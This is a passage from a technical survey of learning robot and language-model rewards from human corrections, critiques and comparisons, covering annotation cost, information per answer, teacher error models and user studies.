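The main 7-billion-parameter model relied on MetaRM more heavily. Only 36,255 of its 164,062 training pairs (22%) had human critiques, and the rest came from other datasets, including ones on maths, code and safety. The critique bonus improved accuracy on all seven sets of judgements, so what MetaRM learned seems to carry over to these other datasets to some extent. Nobody collected human critiques for the remaining pairs, so it isn't known how much better they would have been than MetaRM's predictions. The researchers warn that critiques from one population may not suit people elsewhere.

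### Choosing which outputs people should edit

Misra and colleagues used whatever edits the simulated users made, and Wang and colleagues chose at random which half of the critiques to keep. Neither study tested whether choosing which outputs people edit or critique would make better use of their effort. There is still little research on this question. *Uncovering Scaling Laws for Large Language Models via Inverse Problems* (2025) describes an existing way of choosing responses for human feedback as a heuristic without a principled foundation. Tsvigun, Vasilev and colleagues (2025), in *ATGen*, built a framework for choosing which text-generation examples to annotate, and noted that such uses of active learning had been limited. *ACT as Human* (2025) comes closer because people make corrections, though to labels rather than drafts. One model labels a dataset, another estimates where the labels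 are wrong, and people correct the most likely errors within a budget.

The most direct work is by Mirrokni, Kiyani and colleagues (2026), in *Edit Discovery in Human–AI Interactions*. A company with thousands of AI-written replies a day can't have an editor check them all, so it has to guess which ones the editor would change. It wants to skip few replies that need an edit, without wasting the editor's time on replies that are already fine. If the company knew the probability of an edit for every reply, the best rule would be

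send the reply if P(edit) > threshold + price × cost of checking it

With a threshold of 0.3 and a penalty of 0.05 per minute of checking, a reply that takes one minute to check needs an edit probability above 0.35, and one that takes ten minutes needs a probability above 0.8. The penalty is zero if the editor has time to spare.

In practice, the company has to estimate these probabilities, and it finds out whether a reply needed an edit only if it sends that reply to the editor. The researchers' method, EDIT, raises the threshold when the editor leaves too many replies unchanged and lowers it when there are fewer than the company is willing to accept. The average share of unchanged replies can exceed the company's limit by at most

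(1 + step size) / (step size × number of rounds)

With a step size of 0.1 and 250 rounds, that is 4.4 percentage points. The guarantee holds even if the probability estimates are random, because EDIT can always meet the limit by sending fewer replies. The guarantee doesn't limit how many necessary edits the company misses.

The researchers tested EDIT on a language model's answers to questions in maths, science and general knowledge. In each of 250 rounds, EDIT could send up to five of ten answers to the editor. The main version represented each answer with a small network of 22.7 million parameters and learned from the editor's decisions which answers were likely to need an edit. On all four question sets, this version missed fewer edits than the 70-billion-parameter model that wrote the answers, when that model chose which ones to send. Larger networks missed fewer still, and one with 4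 billion parameters missed the fewest on every set.

The test is easier than real editing in two ways. The researchers counted an answer as needing an edit if it was wrong according to the benchmark, although they checked 200 cases by hand. They also drew the answers repeatedly from a fixed pool. One question set has only 500 problems, so each would come up about five times in 2,500 draws, and EDIT may have done well partly by recognising answers it had already sent.

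A likely edit isn't always informative. If a user has deleted the same greeting from a hundred emails, the next email with that greeting will almost certainly need an edit, but the model will learn very little from it. EDIT would still send that email, whereas a learner that used expected information gain would choose a draft whose edits it couldn't predict. Mirrokni and colleagues did not train a model on the edits they found, so it is unclear whether finding more edits leads to better drafts.

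## How many queries are saved, and how to count them

EDIT takes an editor's time into account, but most research on corrections and critiques counts queries. Changing the unit can change which method looks best. In the cup example, suppose comparing paths A and C takes 20 seconds, because the person has to watch both, and critiquing path A takes 10. The table shows what each is worth as a first question.

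| How the effort is counted | Comparison of A and C | Critique of A |
|---|---|---|
| Per query | 0.48 bits | 0.29 bits |
| Per minute of answering | 1.4 bits | 1.7 bits |
| Per minute, if the robot also takes 30 seconds to choose each question | 0.58 bits | 0.43 bits |

The comparison is more efficient than the critique per query, but less efficient per minute of answering. When the computer is slow, counting the waiting time makes the comparison more efficient again, because the person waits equally long for either type of query. A 30-second wait is short compared with ARC's 14 minutes.

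Computing time also limited the tests of INQUIRE by Fitzgerald and colleagues. In three of their seven tests, the learner that asked only for critiques needed so much computation that they cut off its cost results after 20 questions. At the costs they assumed, 20 critiques equal only five demonstrations, so these results don't show what the learner would have achieved with more critiques.

### The most an answer can tell the learner

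If a teacher can give n different answers, one answer carries at most log₂ n bits. The table applies this limit to eight-step trajectories with four possible moves at each step. *Interaction Considerations in Learning from Humans* (Koppol, Admoni and Simmons) gives the formulas for the number of answers in every row except the third.

| Answer | Possible answers | Most it can carry |
|---|---|---|
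| Comparison of two trajectories | 2 | 1 bit |
| Ranking of four trajectories | 24 | 4.6 bits |
| Critique with at most two changes of label | 58 | 5.9 bits |
| Critique with any pattern of labels | 256 | 8 bits |
| Demonstration | 65,536 | 16 bits |

There are 58 patterns because the first label has two options, and each can continue in 29 ways. The label can stay the same throughout, change once at any of seven places, or change twice at any of 21 pairs of places.

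These ceilings limit how many queries a richer kind of answer can save. Suppose the learner must find eight weights, each with ten possible values. That makes 100 million combinations, or 26.6 bits, so the learner needs at least 27 comparisons or five critiques of the 58-pattern kind. Critiques can therefore cut the number of queries by a factor of about six at most. If each critique takes six times as long as a comparison, the person saves no time even in this ideal case.

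Real answers carry far less information than the ceiling, which is reached only if the learner considers every possible answer equally likely and the teacher never makes a mistake. In practice, neighbouring steps tend to get the same label, and many of the 58 patterns don't fit any plausible reward. Mistakes also greatly reduce the information in an answer. A yes-or-no answer that is right 80% of the time carries at most 0.28 bits, so the learner needs about 3.6 answers per bit. One that is right 60% of the time carries at most 0.03 bits, so the learner needs about 34. No answer can provide more information than the learner lacks, which is only 1.58 bits in the cup example.

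### Five times the work for the same improvement

Kreutzer, Berger and Riezler (2020), in *Correct Me If You Can*, measured both how much effort people's answers took and what a machine translation system learned from them. Ten people worked on German translations of English talks. Each person corrected 100 sentences, marked the wrong words in another 100 (a form of critique), and chose between the two methods for a further 100. Correcting a sentence took about five times as long as marking one.

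The researchers then trained the translation model directly, without a reward function, either to imitate the corrected sentences or to make marked words less likely and unmarked words more likely. BLEU measures overlap with a reference translation, and higher scores are better.

| Training data | Sentences | Relative annotation time | BLEU score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 23.9 |
| All the corrections | 1,035 | 5 | 24.6 |
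| All the markings | 1,042 | 1 | 24.6 |
| A fifth of the corrections | About 207 | 1 | 24.1 |

Corrections and markings did equally well on this score per sentence, but markings did better for the same amount of time. The saving was fivefold in time and twentyfold in clicks and key presses per character. Neither figure supports the "several orders of magnitude" claimed in the paper's conclusion. Markings also became more efficient only after about 5.5 hours of annotation in total.

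Some of the extra work on corrections was unnecessary, because people sometimes rewrote sentences that were already fine. They left 26% of sentences unmarked when marking but only 0.3% unchanged when correcting, although the translations were of similar quality. The model improved just as much when Kreutzer and colleagues replaced each correction with a single number, based on the share of words the person had changed. They suspect that the automatic scores undervalue corrections, because a rewritten sentence may differ from the reference and still be right. But human raters also saw little difference. After training on corrections, they judged 65.2% of translations at least as good as before, compared with 64% after training on markings.

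When the ten participants could choose, they marked 62% of the sentences, but six of them said afterwards that they generally preferred correcting. They preferred it even though it took longer and, because they received a fixed fee, lowered their hourly pay.

### Six kinds of feedback, 10,000 answers each

In the broadest comparison of feedback types, Metz and colleagues used simulated teachers and collected the same number of answers for each type. They tested ratings, comparisons, demonstrations, corrections and two less common types, which were descriptions, where the teacher scores a group of similar situations and actions, and descriptive preferences, where the teacher compares two such groups. Of the ten environments, six involved simulated bodies learning to move, three were driving tasks and one was a robot-arm task. For each environment, the researchers collected 10,000 segments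 of up to 50 steps, or 10,000 groups for the descriptive types. They trained a reward model on each type of feedback, then trained an agent to maximise the learned reward.

To simulate a correction, they restarted the environment at the beginning of a segment and let several expert programs try from there. The best attempt became the correction if it beat the original segment. They used the same attempts as demonstrations, but trained the reward model to score these above random behaviour rather than above the original segment. The corrections were therefore complete expert performances, whereas a person pushing a robot arm may make only a small improvement.

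Descriptions and descriptive preferences generally produced the best agents, though demonstrations did best in the swimming task. Other types of feedback often matched or beat comparisons, but corrections were not generally better than comparisons. The rewards learned from corrections also resembled the true reward less closely than those learned from comparisons did. In an early trial on a running task, corrections were the weakest of five types of feedback.

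How closely a learned reward matched the true one was a poor predictor of the agent's performance. Some learned rewards for a simulated humanoid matched badly but still produced nearly expert agents, while rewards for a four-legged body matched well but produced agents that fell short. Which type of feedback looks better can therefore depend on whether a study measures the reward's accuracy or the agent's behaviour.

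Metz and colleagues also reduced the number of answers, which is closer to a test of query efficiency. Results got worse for every type of feedback, but the drop was relatively small for comparisons and noticeably larger for ratings and descriptions. The test was somewhat unfair to those two, because they had used the full dataset to set the rating scale and the groups.

Adding noise affected the types differently:

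- **Ratings and comparisons:** the learned rewards moved away from the true reward more than with other types.
- **Descriptions:** the rewards were more stable, and the agents trained on them were usually the least affected.
- **Demonstrations:** the rewards matched the true one less well to begin with, but noise changed them less.
- **Corrections:** moderate noise sometimes improved the agent, even though it made the reward model less accurate. The researchers suggest that noise discouraged the model from relying on small differences between similar segments.

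The same noise level did not mean the same rate of mistakes. For comparisons, the researchers added noise to the underlying rewards and reversed an answer if the noise changed which option ranked higher. Most mistakes were therefore on pairs with similar rewards, though the researchers had already removed the closest pairs. For demonstrations, they added noise to the recorded positions and actions. They say that people's mistakes may follow other patterns, such as pressing the wrong button.

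Averaging the reward models from all six types of feedback matched the best single type in the running task but did no better than the average single type in a walking task. In the early trials, combinations without corrections did better than those with them. Adding another type of feedback can therefore take more of the teacher's effort and make the result worse.

Equal numbers of answers can take very different amounts of effort. At 10 seconds each, 10,000 comparisons would take 28 hours. In the translation study, corrections took five times as long as markings. If they also took five times as long as comparisons, 10,000 corrections would take 139 hours. The descriptions would be hard to get from a person, because the simulated teacher reported the exact average reward for each group. Their strong results are partly due to this detailed information.

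### When a small number of answers is enough

Kong and Yang (2023), in *Provably Feedback-Efficient Reinforcement Learning via Active Reward Learning*, prove that the number of answers a learner needs doesn't have to grow with the number of steps it takes in the environment. Ignoring constants and logarithms, their learner needs at most

task length × complexity² / margin²

answers. For a reward based on a weighted sum of features, complexity is roughly the number of features. The margin is how far the teacher's accuracy stays above 50%, so a teacher who is always right at least 80% of the time has a margin of 0.3. Doubling the number of features quadruples the bound. Lowering the accuracy from 80% to 60% multiplies it by nine, close to the ratio between 34 answers per bit and 3.6.

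The method has four steps:

1. The learner explores the environment without any reward and stores the situations and actions it encounters.
2. It considers all the models of the teacher that nearly agree on the questions chosen so far, and finds the stored action on which two of them disagree most. It adds that action to the list and repeats.
3. The teacher labels everything on the list good or bad.
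4. The learner fits a model to the labels and treats an action as good if the model gives "good" a probability above one half.

The teacher can answer the whole list at once, because the choice of questions doesn't depend on the answers. That avoids the waits between ARC's queries.

The proof bounds how quickly the disagreements shrink. After N questions, the disagreements at the chosen actions add up to at most about complexity × √N, so their average is at most about complexity / √N. Because the largest disagreement never increases from one question to the next, no disagreement is larger than the margin once N reaches about complexity² / margin², and the learner can then classify every stored action correctly. The task length enters the bound because the learner repeats this for each time step.

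The result depends on strong assumptions. Every action must have a reward of 0 or 1, although the researchers say the method extends to a fixed set of evenly spaced values. The teacher has to judge that immediate reward, whereas ARC's teacher judges whether an action was the best one available. The teacher must be clearly better than chance on every action, which rules out close calls, and each answer must be independent of the others. The learner's set of models has to include a correct one, and the environment must have either a limited number of states or a particular linear structure.

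Because the rewards are 0 or 1, the learner can learn them exactly. A stricter limit on policy loss then requires more exploration but no more answers. Continuous weights can always be estimated more precisely, so the result doesn't carry over directly to most of the methods for corrections and critiques. In the coactive guarantee for corrections, for example, halving the regret takes four times as many corrections.

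Kong and Yang also ran a small simulation. The learner needed about 70 chosen questions or 200 random ones to come within 0.02 of the best policy. To come within 0.01, it needed about 150 answers and 2,000 steps in the environment. With the number of questions fixed, the average error fell from 0.05 to 0.005 when the margin rose from 0.02 to 0.1. A slightly more reliable teacher can therefore reduce error as much as many extra questions would.

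### What people find quick and what they find hard

Counting answers leaves out how hard each one is to give. Koppol and colleagues measured this with 144 online workers, half of whom taught a simulated spacecraft to land. The workers gave four kinds of answer, five times each:

- flying the craft with four keys (a demonstration)
- giving a landing a thumbs-up or thumbs-down (a critique of the whole trajectory)
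- choosing the better of two landings (a comparison)
- using a slider to select the best part of a landing (a critique of a segment)

Selecting the best part took the longest, followed by comparing. Workers also rated selecting the most demanding, the most frustrating and the hardest to use, and they liked it least. They were more confident in their demonstrations and thumbs than in their selections and comparisons. The other half of the workers, who captioned images, also found their version of the selection task the slowest and hardest, although they preferred thumbs to demonstrations.

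The two kinds of critique were therefore at opposite ends of the scale, so a single effort estimate for "critique" could be badly wrong. ARC uses the harder kind, so it may save less labelling effort with real teachers. INQUIRE uses the easier kind and assumes that it takes a quarter as much effort as a demonstration. In the landing game, the easier critiques and demonstrations did not differ significantly in time. If they take equally long, the demonstration is the better query in the cup example, because it provides 0.43 bits and the critique provides 0.29.

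Flying a simulated craft for a few seconds is much easier than guiding a heavy robot arm, so these results may not apply to physical robots. Koppol and colleagues did not test corrections, and they did not train a learner on the answers to see which were most useful.

Their measures of workload also conflicted. During each task, the workers had to press a key whenever a circle turned pink, and slow reactions were supposed to indicate a heavy mental load. In the captioning task, the workers reacted fastest while giving the kind of answer they rated hardest. The researchers suspect this was because they had more time to notice the circle.

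In *Understanding the Relationship between Interactions and Outcomes in Human-in-the-Loop Machine Learning*, Cui, Koppol and colleagues (2021) warn that duration alone doesn't measure the whole burden on the teacher, and that ratings of mental effort vary greatly between people. They call for one set of measures that applies to every kind of answer. Such measures would need to include physical effort, which was the clearest difference between demonstrations and comparisons in the studies on neglected features.

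Counting corrections can also be misleading because a correction that lasts a few seconds counts the same as one that lasts most of a task. In the user study of *Sequentially Teaching Sequential Tasks (ST)²* (2025), people taught a robot a long task either as a whole or in parts. They spent a lot of time correcting the whole-task version, and felt less time pressure when teaching in parts. Non-experts found it hard to judge when to start and stop a correction, and often kept correcting until the task ended. Five of them mentioned this in their comments.

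People also spend time practising before they demonstrate a task. In *How to Train Your Robots?* (2025), 12 students practised each way of controlling a robot until they felt ready. They needed less practice when they moved the arm by hand than when they controlled it remotely. If a robot needs only five demonstrations, practice could be a large part of the total effort.

### What a fair test would hold fixed

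A fair test would have the same people give each kind of answer, in a varied order and through comparable interfaces. Every learner would start with the same features and earlier data, and choose its questions equally carefully. Otherwise, comparing critiques on chosen questions with corrections on random ones could just show that choosing questions helps. The instructions should also match, since they can change how a learner should interpret the answers, as Merker and colleagues found with demonstrations.

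The test would set a target for policy loss in situations the teacher hasn't shown, and measure the total time each learner takes to reach it. That time should include practice, watching and waiting for the computer. The number of queries and the workload should be reported separately, because a designer with one tired user will weigh them differently from one with a thousand paid annotators. The answers should come from people, and each kind of answer needs its own β.

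The translation study comes closest to this, because it used the same ten people, one interface and one starting model, and measured what the model learned. But everyone corrected their 100 sentences before marking any, so practice may explain some of the fivefold difference in time.

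## How accurate teachers must be, and how accurate they are

Most results on corrections and critiques come from simulated teachers that rarely or never make a mistake. Real teachers get distracted, misjudge distances and push in the wrong direction. A learner that expects fewer mistakes than its teacher makes can become confident in the wrong reward, and choosing informative questions won't protect it. The methods described so far make some or all of these assumptions about the teacher:

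| Assumption | A method that relies on it |
|---|---|
| The teacher recognises the best action | ARC, where "good" means that nothing else would have been better |
| The teacher steps in when the robot is about to fail | MILE, which treats inaction as evidence that the robot was doing well enough |
| The teacher lets good behaviour pass | MILE again, because it treats stepping in as evidence of a problem |
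| A correction improves what it changes | The basic weight update from pushes |
| Mistakes are random and happen at a known rate | Any method with a fixed β |

### One mistaken label

Suppose the teacher cares only about speed, so path A is the best path, but the teacher marks it "bad" by mistake. A learner with β = 1 assigns this mistake a probability of 29%, so the true hypothesis, H1, keeps a probability of 14%. A learner with β = 5 assigns the mistake a probability of only 0.7%, so the probability of H1 drops to 0.3%.

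The learner can also allow for labels that are simply the wrong way round, perhaps because the teacher pressed the wrong button:

P(teacher answers "bad" | w) = (1 − flip rate) × P(bad | w) + flip rate × P(good | w)

With β = 5 and a flip rate of 10%, the learner still assigns H1 a probability of about 6%. The table compares this with other settings. Each cell gives the probability that the learner assigns to the teacher's true hypothesis after one label on path A.

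| Learner's model of the teacher | Speed-only teacher says "bad" by mistake | Speed-only teacher correctly says "good" | Caution-only teacher says "good" by mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| β = 1 | 14% | 74% | 4% |
| β = 2.2 | 5% | 91% | 0.1% |
| β = 5 | 0.3% | 99.3% | under 0.001% |
| β = 5, 10% of labels flipped | 6% | 81% | 9% |

Allowing for random flips makes correct answers count for less, as the middle column shows. The last column shows that lowering β has a different effect. With β = 2.2, the learner also assigns about a 10% chance to the speed-only teacher mislabeling path A, but only a 0.1% chance to the caution-only teacher making the opposite mistake, because A is three points worse than the best path for that teacher. The usual formula treats mistakes as likely only on close calls, whereas a slip of the finger is just as likely on an easy question. *Residual Reward Models* (2025),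 which tests a reward learner with both kinds of simulated teacher, notes that a teacher who flips answers at random produces labels that no reward function can explain.

If a label covers several steps, the learner must allow for error in the judgement as a whole. Suppose the teacher wrongly marks a four-step stretch as bad, and each step counts as much as the label on path A. If the learner allows for a separate 10% chance of a flip on each step, H1 is left with a probability of 0.01%, because four unlikely flips would be needed to explain the labels. If the learner allows for one flip of the whole judgement, H1 keeps a probability of 5%.

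Cui and Niekum tested ARC with wrong labels on 100 random grids with 16 features, at noise levels of 10%, 20% and 40%. At 40%, lowering β from 100 to 50, 20 or 10 could reduce the policy loss. Labels that noisy carry very little information, so even a well-chosen β can't make learning fast. They suggest that a learner could set β separately for each label, according to how well the label agrees with the other evidence. This would limit the damage from an isolated wrong label, but it could also make the learner ignore a correct label that contradicts its earlier beliefs.

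### Mistakes that repeat

Random mistakes matter less as the teacher gives more answers. Suppose the speed-only teacher labels path A ten times and gets it wrong twice. With β = 1, the probability of H1 still rises to 99.95%, because the eight correct labels outweigh the two mistakes.

Suppose that path A looks longer than path B from where the teacher is standing, so the teacher marks A "bad" all ten times. The probability of H1 falls to 0.0006%. Each repetition makes the learner more certain, although the later labels only repeat the same misperception. Lowering β slows this but doesn't reverse it, and a model with random flips does no better, because ten flips in a row are extremely unlikely under that model.

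The noise tests on ARC therefore represent a fairly mild problem. The same caution applies to the tests by Metz and colleagues, who found that noise affected types of feedback differently but did not model biases shared across many answers. Researchers have to observe people teaching to find out which mistakes people make and whether those mistakes follow a pattern.

### Sixty people supervising a robot

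Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback*, tested several of these assumptions with 60 people. As in the study of correction timing, the robot made 64 attempts per person to put coloured blocks into matching holes, and it only appeared to learn. Without help, it would have succeeded in 25% of attempts for half of the participants and 75% for the other half. In half of the planned failures, the robot headed for a hole of the wrong colour, and in the rest it missed the holes entirely.

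The researchers also varied how the robot moved. It took an efficient path, exaggerated its movement to make its goal obvious early, or first headed towards the wrong hole. This gave six conditions with ten people in each. Participants believed they would earn more if the robot succeeded more often, but everyone received the full bonus.

The paper reports these average error rates:

| Mistake | Poor robot (25% success) | Good robot (75% success) | p |
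|---|---|---|---|
| Missed corrections, as a share of planned failures | 11.3% | 2.8% | < 0.0001 |
| Unnecessary corrections, as a share of planned successes | 2.0% | 9.8% | 0.017 |

The researchers had expected the opposite, that people would trust a good robot and miss its failures, and distrust a poor one and interrupt its successes. To explain the results, they suggest that people hold a good robot to a higher standard and give a poor one the benefit of the doubt.

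The timing of the corrections fits this explanation. When the robot moved efficiently or made its goal obvious, people corrected the good robot with about 14% to 16% of its path left, on average, and the poor robot with only 4% to 5% left. People supervising a good robot can therefore correct a deviation that they would let pass in a poor one, so a learner can't rely on a fixed threshold for when people step in. Making the robot's goal more obvious did not significantly change how accurately people predicted failures.

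The rate of unnecessary corrections also varied a lot between people. With the good robot, it averaged 9.8% with a standard deviation of 17 percentage points, so a few people must have interrupted far more often than the rest. A learner that assumed the same error rate for everyone would give too much weight to those people's corrections and too little to everyone else's.

These people had an unusually easy judgement to make, because a red block obviously belongs in a red hole. Someone judging how close a cup may come to a laptop has no such standard and could well be less consistent.

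### What silence says about the robot

A learner that uses silence as evidence needs an estimate of how often uncorrected attempts would have failed, and the error rates above provide one. The poor robot made 1,920 attempts, of which 1,440 were planned failures. If people missed 11.3% of these, 162 failures went uncorrected, along with about 470 successes, so about 26% of uncorrected attempts were failures. The same calculation for the good robot gives 13 failures among 1,312 uncorrected attempts, or 1%.

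The paper reports very different figures for the same quantity, and the correction counts in its appendix don't match the error rates either.

| | Poor robot | Good robot |
|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected attempts that hid a failure, as reported | 4.1% | 7.1% |
| The same share, calculated from the error rates | 26% | 1% |
| Number of corrections implied by the error rates | 1,287 | 608 |
| Number of corrections in the appendix | 1,411 | 539 |

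A likely explanation is that the paper swapped the share of failures that people missed with the share of silences in which the robot had failed. If people missed 4.1% of the poor robot's failures and 7.1% of the good robot's, they would have made about 1,391 and 588 corrections, which is closer to the counts in the appendix, though not exact. The poor robot would then have failed in 11% of the cases where people stayed silent, and the good robot in 3%, which almost matches the 11.3% and 2.8% that the paper reports as missed corrections.

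If the measures were swapped, people missed a larger share of the good robot's failures, as the researchers had predicted. The result for unnecessary corrections is the same either way.

A learner that records every uncorrected attempt as a success would be wrong more often with the poor robot than with the good one, mainly because the poor robot fails much more often. This holds whether or not the measures were swapped. Wang and colleagues' advice to be more careful about treating silence as approval when the robot is good is therefore backwards for such a learner. Even in the paper's own figures, the difference between the robots is not significant once the first four attempts are left out (p = 0.054).

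The advice could still be right for a learner that already has the robot's failure rate and must work out how much silence should change its estimate. With the error rates as reported, silence is 9 times as likely after a planned success as after a planned failure for the poor robot, and 32 times as likely for the good one. If the measures were swapped, the ratios would be 24 for the poor robot and 13 for the good one, so silence would be weaker evidence with the good robot. The researchers would have to check the original data to settle this.

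They also argue that missed corrections do more harm than unnecessary ones, because a missed correction can make a failure look like correct behaviour, while an unnecessary one still ends in the right place. This argument holds if the robot learns from where the person puts the block, but it is weaker if the robot treats the correction as a comparison, because it then ranks its own successful path below the person's.

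The finding on unnecessary corrections matters for active learning because a robot that chooses informative behaviour will sometimes do something odd on purpose, and people interrupt odd behaviour sooner when the robot is usually good. The researchers therefore suggest that a good robot should explore less. They also suggest it might make occasional harmless mistakes to lower people's expectations, but they tested neither idea.

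### Corrections that don't improve anything

A well-timed correction can still be a poor one. Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026), in *Q-OIL*, measured this with eight people, all familiar with controlling robots remotely, who supervised a simulated robot arm as it learned three tasks. For each task, the researchers trained a separate policy to do it well and used that policy's estimates of each action's value to judge what people did.

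The person's action was better than the robot's in 51.8% to 69.9% of cases, and the low end of that range is barely above chance. After a typical action during a correction, the robot needed about 3.2 times as many steps to finish the task as it would have after the best action, compared with 1.9 times for ordinary human demonstrations. In 30.1% of the stretches where a person was in control, the robot ended up further from finishing the task than when the person took over.

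These numbers may understate how useful the corrections were. The reference policy has its own way of doing each task, so it can rate a correction too low when the person grasps an object from the other side. The participants also had to take over in the middle of a movement, using a controller that is harder to handle than their own arm. But a learner receives only what the person managed to do, so if it treats every corrected action as better than the robot's own, it will be wrong in roughly a third to a half of cases.

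Wang and colleagues found a positive correlation between effort and precision in all six of their conditions. They took this as support for another common assumption, that pushing harder makes a correction more precise, so that people trade effort against accuracy. But the largest correlation was only 0.18 and four of the six were below 0.07, so a robot could learn almost nothing about the precision of a correction from the force behind it.

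*Teaching is a Process* (2026), a framework for how people decide to teach a robot, also finds that teachers give very different reasons for responding. Some judge the robot against the requirements of the task ("it fails to even touch the box"), and others against how they think its learning is going. In this account, people respond when the robot's behaviour conflicts with their own idea of the task or the robot, an idea that may not match what the robot is actually doing. A teacher who misunderstands what the robot can do may make the same mistake every time.

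### Fitting β to each kind of answer

A learner can estimate β from a person's answers instead of guessing it. In *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) add a calibration stage in which they tell the person which reward function to use, ask for answers of each kind, and choose the β for each kind that makes those answers most probable. Someone who demonstrates clumsily but compares well gets a low β for demonstrations and a high one for comparisons.

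The simulations used grids whose squares had four colours, each with its own reward. Calibration used five answers for each of four known rewards. The learner then inferred an unknown reward from five more answers. When the simulated teacher was very noisy, the fitted β gave much lower regret than a default of 1 and did about as well as the true β.

Setting β too high did more harm than setting it too low. The reason is that if the teacher picks an option worth less than the best one, the probability of that answer under the true reward is at most

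exp(−β × reward lost by the mistake)

After a single mistake, the probability the learner gives the true reward therefore falls exponentially as β rises. If the teacher never errs, the true reward remains among the best explanations however low β is, though a low β leaves the learner less certain of it. When there is no good estimate of β, Ghosal and colleagues advise choosing a value that is probably too low.

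This advice applies mainly to interpreting answers the learner already has. When the learner also chooses the kind of question, a β that is too low can make it avoid the questions a person answers best. In one simulation, the teacher was very good at comparisons (β = 10) and very poor at demonstrations (β = 0.1). A learner that assumed β = 1 for every kind of question chose its questions badly, and using the right values to choose them mattered a great deal.

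Even when β is the same for every kind of answer, its value affects which kind is most informative. In the cup example, raising β from 1 to 5 increases the information from comparing A with C from 0.48 to only 0.67 bits, but increases the information from a demonstration from 0.43 to 1.51 bits. Ghosal and colleagues also found, in their grids, that comparisons were more informative with an unreliable teacher and demonstrations with a reliable one, so always asking for demonstrations first won't suit every teacher.

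They also tested whether a fitted β could make up for systematic errors:

- **Short-sightedness:** the teacher gives too little weight to later rewards. Fitting β helped, except when the bias was so extreme that almost any reward explained the teacher's behaviour equally well.
- **Attention to extremes:** the teacher cares too much about the most intense moment. Fitting β helped here as well.
- **Optimism or pessimism:** the teacher misjudges how likely good and bad outcomes are. Fitting β did not help.

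With the first two biases combined, regret was 0.37 for the default β, 0.11 for the fitted one and 0.05 for a learner that knew the biases exactly. Optimism was harder to handle because the best β varied with the reward, so a value from the calibration stage didn't carry over to the real task. With strong optimism, no combination of reward and β could reproduce the teacher's behaviour.

Seven people gave demonstrations and comparisons for five known rewards. Demonstrating was deliberately difficult because the grid advanced six times a second and the marker kept sliding unless the person pressed a key. The researchers fitted β on four of the rewards and tested it on the fifth. The fitted β significantly improved learning over β = 1 for demonstrations (p = 0.02) and for questions the learner chose itself (p = 0.0001). It made no significant difference for comparisons, which people answered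 almost perfectly.

The method relies on the person answering questions where the learner already knows what they should want, and on their being equally reliable in the real task. Ghosal and colleagues say it may be hard to get someone to adopt a given reward function. Calibration also adds to the teacher's work, since the simulated teacher gave 20 calibration answers before the five that taught the robot anything new. This extra work is worthwhile only if the learner can reuse β for many tasks. A robot can instead estimate β from the corrections themselves, as in the work on missing features, but a low value may then mean that the robot lacks a feature.

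### Updates that tolerate bad corrections

If a person pushes too hard, a robot that keeps only a single best guess at the weights may swing from ignoring an object to avoiding it and back again. Mehta, Meng and colleagues (2023), in *StROL*, make the update itself less sensitive to mistakes. They want each correction to bring the estimate closer to the true weights, which happens when

step size² × |update|² − 2 × step size × (error · update) < 0

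The error is the true weights minus the current ones, and the dot means multiplying matching components and adding the results. Suppose the true weights are (1, 1), the robot starts at (1, 0), and the person corrects path A to path B. The error is (0, 1) and the update is (−1, 2). With a step size of 0.25, the left side is 0.31 − 1 = −0.69, so the estimate improves. With a step size of 1, the left side is 5 − 4 = 1, so the estimate gets worse even though the correction was perfect.

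A robot can't check this condition while it is learning, because it doesn't know the true weights. StROL therefore trains a neural network in advance to adjust the usual update so that the condition holds as often as possible. To train the network, it samples many possible true weights and simulates a person who teaches them with some noise. The adjustment can never be larger than the usual update, so the person can still teach the robot something the designer didn't expect.

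The researchers tested this on simulated drivers and a simulated robot arm, comparing it with several other update rules, including updating one feature at a time and ignoring corrections that the known features can't explain.

| How the simulated person differed from the training | Driving | Robot arm |
|---|---|---|
| Little or not at all | StROL better | StROL better |
| Much more noise and bias | About the same as most alternatives | StROL better |
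| Wanted things the designer had not anticipated | About the same | About the same |

In one study, 12 people taught a real robot arm three tasks. They spent less time correcting it with StROL than with either alternative, and its behaviour had lower regret (p < 0.05). Some people gave up on the alternatives after a few corrections. However, for two of the three tasks, the desired behaviour was one of the three or four included in StROL's training. Part of its advantage must come from this rough advance information about what people would ask for, which would also explain why the advantage disappeared in simulation when that information was wrong.

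StROL needs an accurate idea of either what people are likely to want or how they make mistakes. It beat the alternatives when it had one of these, and did better when it had both.

### Modelling the mistakes themselves

β treats all mistakes as the same kind of noise. Newer work tries to describe where and when people go wrong. The search by Merker and colleagues for neglected features is one example, and it needs simulated examples of what neglect looks like.

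Teegavarapu and colleagues model when people step in. In their data, the robot's latest action was about equally good whether or not a person intervened at that moment. Interventions tended to follow a stretch in which the robot had made little progress or had lost ground. Their model makes an intervention likely when

value of the situation now − value a short time ago < threshold

They tested it on interventions that they had not used to fit it:

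| Rule for predicting interventions | Share of predictions that were right | Share of interventions predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Random, at the same overall rate as people | 8% | 8% |
| The robot's latest action is poor | 11% | 45% |
| Recent progress is too slow | 18% | 61% |

The progress rule is the best of the three, but more than four in five of its predictions were still false alarms. It also needs a good estimate of how valuable each situation is, which a robot learning an unknown reward doesn't have.

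The model may be more useful for building better simulated teachers. Four people supervised a robot while it learned with each of six methods, and the researchers ranked the methods by final success rate. A simulated teacher that followed the progress rule and gave imperfect corrections produced the same ranking. A simulated teacher that reacted to single poor actions produced a different ranking, which favoured a method that imitates people's corrections. Many results on corrections and critiques rest on simulated teachers, so some of their rankings of methods might also change if people did the teaching.

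The learning method Q-OIL doesn't need an estimate of how often people are wrong. It gives the robot a small bonus for actions taken during an intervention, which encourages it to try what the person did. The bonus applies only to the intervention itself, because otherwise the robot would also learn to value the mistakes that led to it. As interventions become rarer, the bonus has less effect and the robot learns mainly from the task's own reward.

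When Q-OIL was used to improve a pretrained robot policy, people controlled the robot for 18.1% of the time in a bag-packing task, compared with 25.2% for a similar method without the bonus. In a pouring task, the shares were 10.7% and 23.8%. But Q-OIL can allow for mistakes by the teacher only because it receives a separate signal when the task succeeds. A robot learning from corrections how close a cup may come to a laptop has no such signal.
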